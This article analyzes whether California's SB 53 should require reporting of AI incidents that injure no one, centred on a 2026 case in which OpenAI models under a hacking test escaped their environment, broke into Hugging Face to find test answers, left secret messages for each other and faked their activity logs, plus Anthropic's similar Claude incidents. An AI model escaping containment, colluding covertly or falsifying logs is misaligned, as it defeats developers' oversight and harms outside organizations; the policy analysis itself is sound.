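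The signed law lets companies meet its incident-reporting requirement through a federal standard, but this option is much narrower than what Lehane requested. Suppose a company has an agreement letting CAISI test its models, and one of those models later escapes the company's control and kills someone. Under Lehane's proposal, the company would not have had to report this to California, even if the agreement did not cover incidents. SB 53 requires a report to OES unless the company has opted to follow a federal incident-reporting standard that OES has designated. OES may designate only federal standards, so the EU code cannot qualify, even though it has its own incident rules.

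OpenAI's letter may have led to this clause. The timing fits, since the clause was absent from the July texts and present by September 5. KQED also linked to a Politico story about the September amendments whose web address includes the words "apparent input from OpenAI". But Anthropic and others also preferred national rules, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave its own reason for the clause, that it might lay the groundwork for a national standard on incident reporting. A year later OpenAI was asking California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

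## Should an event that hurt no one be reportable?

Under SB 53, an event that hurt no one is usually not reportable. Three of the four triggers apply only after a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception trigger can cover a near miss.

People who want near misses reported argue that these events give warning while there is still time to act, and that often only the developer knows about them. People who prefer the harm requirement argue that an injury is easy to recognize. They expect wider triggers to be vague, to overwhelm OES with trivial reports, and to put details of security weaknesses in a state office. The dispute was mostly about hypothetical events in 2025, but a real one occurred in July 2026.

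### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one public and one unreleased, could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

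Assuming OpenAI trained these models with enough computing power for them to count as frontier models, the weights trigger and the catastrophe trigger still clearly don't apply, since the break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. "Loss of control" is a natural description of what happened, but that trigger also requires a death or an injury, so it makes no difference under SB 53 whether OpenAI lost control in the legal sense. John Lindsay, who represented the company at the Assembly hearing on August 10, would not say whether it had.

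Whether the deception trigger applies is much less clear. Mission Local reported that a METR investigation found AI agents in the test had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. A developer relies on logs to see what its models are doing, so faking them looks like deception of the developer. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to score well on a test, and that any effect on its monitoring was incidental.

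The exception for evaluations does not obviously cover a test of hacking skill. A lawyer for the company might answer that any realistic hacking test encourages a model to hide its actions. That is a decent argument about what the agents did inside the test environment, but it is much weaker for anything they did to hide a break-in at another company, which was not part of the test.

The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The models had attacked a real company with no human directing them, which is close to one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. But they were trying to get test answers, which is far from causing 50 deaths. There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, but a developer could reject it in good faith.

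OES rejected it. Jonathan Snow, an OES official, testified on August 10 that the break-in fell below the threshold. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did not publish their findings until late August, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. In September an OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the law didn't cover this one.

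Legislators may not have known that the bill raised this question. The Assembly's background paper described the reporting duty as covering deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion, and left out the deception trigger. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, also left it out when she listed the thresholds at the hearing.

The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report with OES anyway. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports, and he gave no figure, according to the CalMatters transcript. But he said the state had learned of this and similar incidents through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation", which suggests that no company had filed a mandatory report. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of the statement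 does not name them. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation.

### Would earlier reports have helped?

Warning signs appeared before July. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Snow testified that the company had seen similar misbehavior from its agents in the weeks before the break-in but had not fixed the problem in time. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another May incident, in which agents hijacked a German website.

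If near misses had been reportable, OES might have received a report by early June, but it is less clear what the office would have done with it. SB 53 gives OES no power to stop a test, and in August the office was still writing procedures for handling serious AI reports. OES could have asked OpenAI hard questions, but the break-in might well have happened anyway.

There is better evidence that companies can learn where to look from another company's incident. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic might never have found these cases if OpenAI had kept quiet. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that an outside firm running the tests had left an internet connection open, while Anthropic had told the models in their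 instructions that they were offline.

However, Anthropic was reacting to a public disclosure. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and other developers are not among the bodies OES may share them with. A near-miss report would have prompted Anthropic's review only if OES had turned it into a general warning. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

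Hugging Face saw the July incident first, so the argument that only the developer sees a near miss doesn't apply well there. The argument is stronger for events that never leave the company, such as when a model escapes its test environment but staff catch it before it gets any further. When KQED covered the break-in in July, it asked how often this had happened at companies that decided not to mention it. At that point, KQED noted, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures; Meta disclosed one within weeks.

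Near misses also matter because serious harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one escape in 100 injures somebody. If the law required harm before an event was reportable, the state would miss 99 escapes on average before it received its first report, and it couldn't tell whether escapes were becoming more common. This fits poorly with the Legislature's stated aim of giving authorities timely information about new dangers.

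### The objections to reporting near misses

The objection that reporting triggers would be too vague without a harm requirement is strong for loss of control but weak for stolen weights. A company that confirms that an intruder copied its weights knows what happened, even if nobody was hurt. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, whether or not anyone was injured. The San Francisco Public Press summed up SB 53's different approach to hacking as "no harm, no need to report".

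"Loss of control" is a vague term, but the harm requirement means developers have to interpret it less often. If an AI agent injures someone, the developer still has to decide whether the agent was out of control. Without the requirement, developers would have to decide this every time an agent ignored an instruction, which could be many times a day.

The number of reports depends almost entirely on which events lawmakers make reportable. Lindsay testified that outside investigators were helping OpenAI go through billions of agent actions, and a duty to report every attempt to get around a restriction would be useless to everyone. A duty to report only unauthorized access to another organization's systems would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic's review found three such cases in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. The Governor's office has referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in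 which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and OES could read that many reports.

A report due within 15 days may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and it could be stolen if the government office holding it were hacked. Bauer-Kahan mentioned at the hearing that a cyberattack had just forced a California city to shut down its technology, including its 911 systems. But SB 53 requires only a short, plain statement, which need not explain how the intrusion worked. OES already receives large developers' summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which may be at least as sensitive. The risk of theft seems a stronger reason to keep reports brief and store them carefully than to go without them.

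The 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to search its old logs, and if each case it found had carried a reporting deadline and a possible fine, another company in its position might have decided not to search. Aviation deals with a similar problem by protecting people who come forward. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SB 53 has no equivalent protection. Another solution is to require monitoring, so that companies can't avoid discovering incidents.

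### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote in a LinkedIn post that SB 53 should require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). By serious incidents it meant conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise that organization's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), it was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. The request left the Legislature only ten days to act before that year's deadline for passing bills.

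Monitoring alone would not have informed the state. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company had advocated "prompt written notice to affected parties" in California. The duty would apply when a model under development or evaluation broke through another organization's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

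This proposal would not require an injury, but the notice would go to the victim. In July, Hugging Face would have received a letter about a break-in it had already found and stopped, and OES would have received nothing. The proposal also wouldn't cover stolen weights, or a model that escapes but reaches no outside system. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI was still deciding which ones should count.

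He also listed SB 53 among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported". That overstates OpenAI's support, since his 2025 letter had asked California to accept other frameworks in place of its own requirements.

Some observers suspected a competitive motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the new requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would have to pay for more staff and monitoring technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that OpenAI had warned a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. Kimura accepted that the protections might still be needed.

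The suspicion is reasonable for monitoring, which OpenAI described as slow and expensive to build, but much less so for incident reporting. A developer that already knows what happened can write a short statement cheaply, and SB 53 already requires frontier developers of every size to be able to write one.

At the hearing eleven days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's Guru was asked about SB 53's limits and raised a different gap. She suggested looking at whether the computing threshold was too high, because less capable models were now doing dangerous things too. She said one of the models in Anthropic's own three incidents was not a frontier model. If she was using the term as SB 53 does, the law would not have required a report about that model even if it had injured someone. Guru, who works on the technical side and left most policy questions to a colleague, took no position on the harm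 requirement.

The trade groups' 2025 complaint about vague triggers would apply to only part of OpenAI's plan. Actual unauthorized access to another organization's systems is fairly concrete, but monitoring for conduct that "could" compromise someone's information is closer to what the groups objected to.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a broader definition than SB 53. It covered the theft or escape of model weights even if no one was injured, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text much closer to SB 53. Snow described the New York law as "very similar" to California's, and it appears to have adopted the harm requirement too. Its main advantage over SB 53 is a shorter reporting deadline.

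By contrast, companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the type of harm. One type is a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of model weights, even by the model itself.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
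|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Not reportable | Apparently not reportable | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Only if the deception trigger applies | Apparently the same | Only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a serious breach or serious property damage |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious breach; 2 to 15 days for other harms |

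The code that OpenAI offered as a substitute in 2025 is broader than SB 53 on stolen weights and on property damage, for which it has no $1 billion minimum. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, with a report due within five days of OpenAI learning that its models were involved. Coverage of the unreleased model is less certain because the EU's rules mainly concern models on the European market, but the other model was already public.

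California might not have been better off accepting the substitute, because OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office in Brussels and OES would have had no right to a copy. California could get most of the benefit by copying the code's category of serious breaches into its own definition of a critical safety incident.

### Proposals to change the definition

California has not amended the definition since Newsom signed SB 53. In September 2026, amid alarm about rogue AI incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. In its announcement, the governor's office proposed to "expand safety incident reporting" and to give the state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

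The announcement does not specify which incidents the state would add. "Expand" could mean dropping the harm requirement, asking for more detail in each report, or covering more developers. The shutdown power makes the choice more important, because a state that can order a shutdown has much more use for an early warning than OES had in the summer of 2026. A report that arrives only after an injury may come too late for a shutdown to do much good.

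The Carnegie report, published eight days earlier, also leaves the question open. In its summary, Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors wrote that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treated how to sort incident reports as one of the important early choices. The summary does not say whether an incident can be serious if it hurts nobody. Its example of a report that governments will want concerns a model that has caused serious harm. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since moved to OES, where he may have to help answer the question in practice.

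Changing the definition will require a new law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the law changes, a developer whose model breaks into another company without injuring anyone can follow the precedent of July 2026, when OES concluded that no report was due.
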